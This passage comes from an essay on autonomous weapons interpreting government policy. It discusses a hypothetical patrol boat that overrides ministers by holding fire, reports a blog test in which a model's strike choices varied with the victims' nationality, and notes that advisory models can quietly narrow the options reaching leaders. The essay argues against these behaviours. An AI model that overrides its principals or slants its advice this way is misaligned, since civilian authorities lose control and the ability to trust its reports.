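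A model that answers the same question differently on a second attempt is still unreliable, however artificial the question. League and Dawson's result is also less reassuring for weapons than for war games, because armed forces always give a weapon an explicit objective instead of leaving it to choose its own.

### The strategic robot problem

Even if later models become consistent and interpret political situations as well as an experienced diplomat, a problem Roff described in a 2014 article, *The Strategic Robot Problem*, would remain. Most of the debate was about whether a machine could distinguish soldiers from civilians, but Roff looked at how armed forces choose targets. Staff begin with the commander's objectives, work out what would advance them, and then list targets. A bridge goes on the list because destroying it helps a particular plan. Drawing up the list is therefore part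 of making strategy, and Roff argues that giving this task to a machine undermines the chain of command and makes the people in it redundant.

Applied to the government's purpose, the argument becomes a dilemma:

1. A weapon that understands too little about politics may defeat its government's policy, as the drones in the strait did.
2. A weapon that understands enough to decide whether an attack serves the policy begins to make policy, which is the government's job.

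Suppose the ministers think pressure is working and want to keep sinking armed boats until the neighbour signs an agreement. A very capable autonomous patrol boat calculates that sparing the boats would bring a signature sooner, and holds fire. Even if it is right, it has no more authority to override civilian leaders than being right gave MacArthur, if civilians have a right to be wrong, as Feaver holds.

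Human officers and ambassadors interpret policy every day without usurping ministers' authority, because ministers have granted them discretion and can question them, replace them and learn how they think. Their errors also vary from person to person, whereas 200 boats running the same model would all apply the same interpretation, including any errors in it.

A machine may interpret political purpose according to preferences that nobody in government chose. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, ran an informal test in which a leader can save 1,000 civilians by destroying a missile battery, but the strike kills 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when those civilians were American, and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and 32 runs on a personal blog are weak evidence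 about any model. Still, a navy could buy weapons with a preference like this without knowing it, and those weapons would both misinterpret their government's policy and replace it with another.

### Machines that advise

One option is to have the machine interpret political purpose and leave every decision to people. In the convoy case, a model at the ministry with access to both the leaders' agreement and the admiral's orders could have pointed out the conflict between them before the patrol boats met anyone. The weapon would not need to understand politics, and the model's unstable answers would matter less because an official could check a warning against the documents. But the leaders would have had to trust the system with a secret agreement they had not yet shared with their own admiral.

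A model's advice can also become a decision in practice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues note that models may still shape the options that reach those people. A model that leaves out the option to concede narrows its government's policy without giving an order. A model at headquarters also cannot help a weapon that is already out of contact.

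### Weapons that may only hold fire or ask

A more limited power may suit a weapon at sea. Its software could interpret the situation only to refrain from an attack that its orders allow or to ask for instructions, never to add a target. Rules of engagement set a precedent, since lower commanders can generally tighten but not loosen them. Petrov similarly gave his superiors a doubtful assessment of a warning, without launching or cancelling anything himself. Some existing systems can also pause an attack when they detect civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites, according to the Belfer Center. Unlike civilians or symbols, however, a ceasefire is not visible to a camera.

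The case for this arrangement is that a mistaken pause is often easier to correct than a mistaken attack. If the navy spares a boat on Wednesday, it can still sink it on Thursday, but that is too late if the boat was about to fire on a merchant ship. If every boat in a fleet declined to attack for the same reason, the result would be a ceasefire that no government had declared. An enemy could also learn to cover its launchers and approach as if it were going home. GPT-5.2's opponents in Payne's open-ended games exploited its restraint in much the same way.

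Ministers could keep the judgment for themselves by setting a penalty for each mistake in advance. Suppose they assign 50 units to sinking a boat on its way home, 10 to letting an attacker through, and 1 to interrupting an official with a question. The software estimates *p*, the chance that the boat is going home. Firing has an expected penalty of 50*p*, and holding fire has an expected penalty of 10(1 − *p*). Without a radio link to ask an official, the weapon should hold fire if *p* is above about 17 per cent. If the talks are close to success and the ministers raise the 50 to 190, that threshold falls to 5 per cent.

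With a radio link, asking has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between 2 and 90 per cent. That covers most boats, so officials would face a stream of questions and might begin to approve attacks without thinking. To reduce the questions, the ministers would have to give more weight to the burden of interruptions and accept more mistakes. They may also be unable to put a number on a lost peace. The calculation also relies on a steady estimate of *p*, and the benchmark's results on repeated questions give reason to doubt that models can provide one. The benchmark did not let models request more information, so it did not measure whether they would ask at the right times.

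In the convoy case, the enemy boat would have needed just over a minute and a half at 30 knots to come within rocket range. In that time, a patrol boat with the power to hold fire could have moved between the enemy boat and the merchant ships and sent a question to the admiral. The admiral did not know about the agreement either, and would have answered that the five-mile line still applied.
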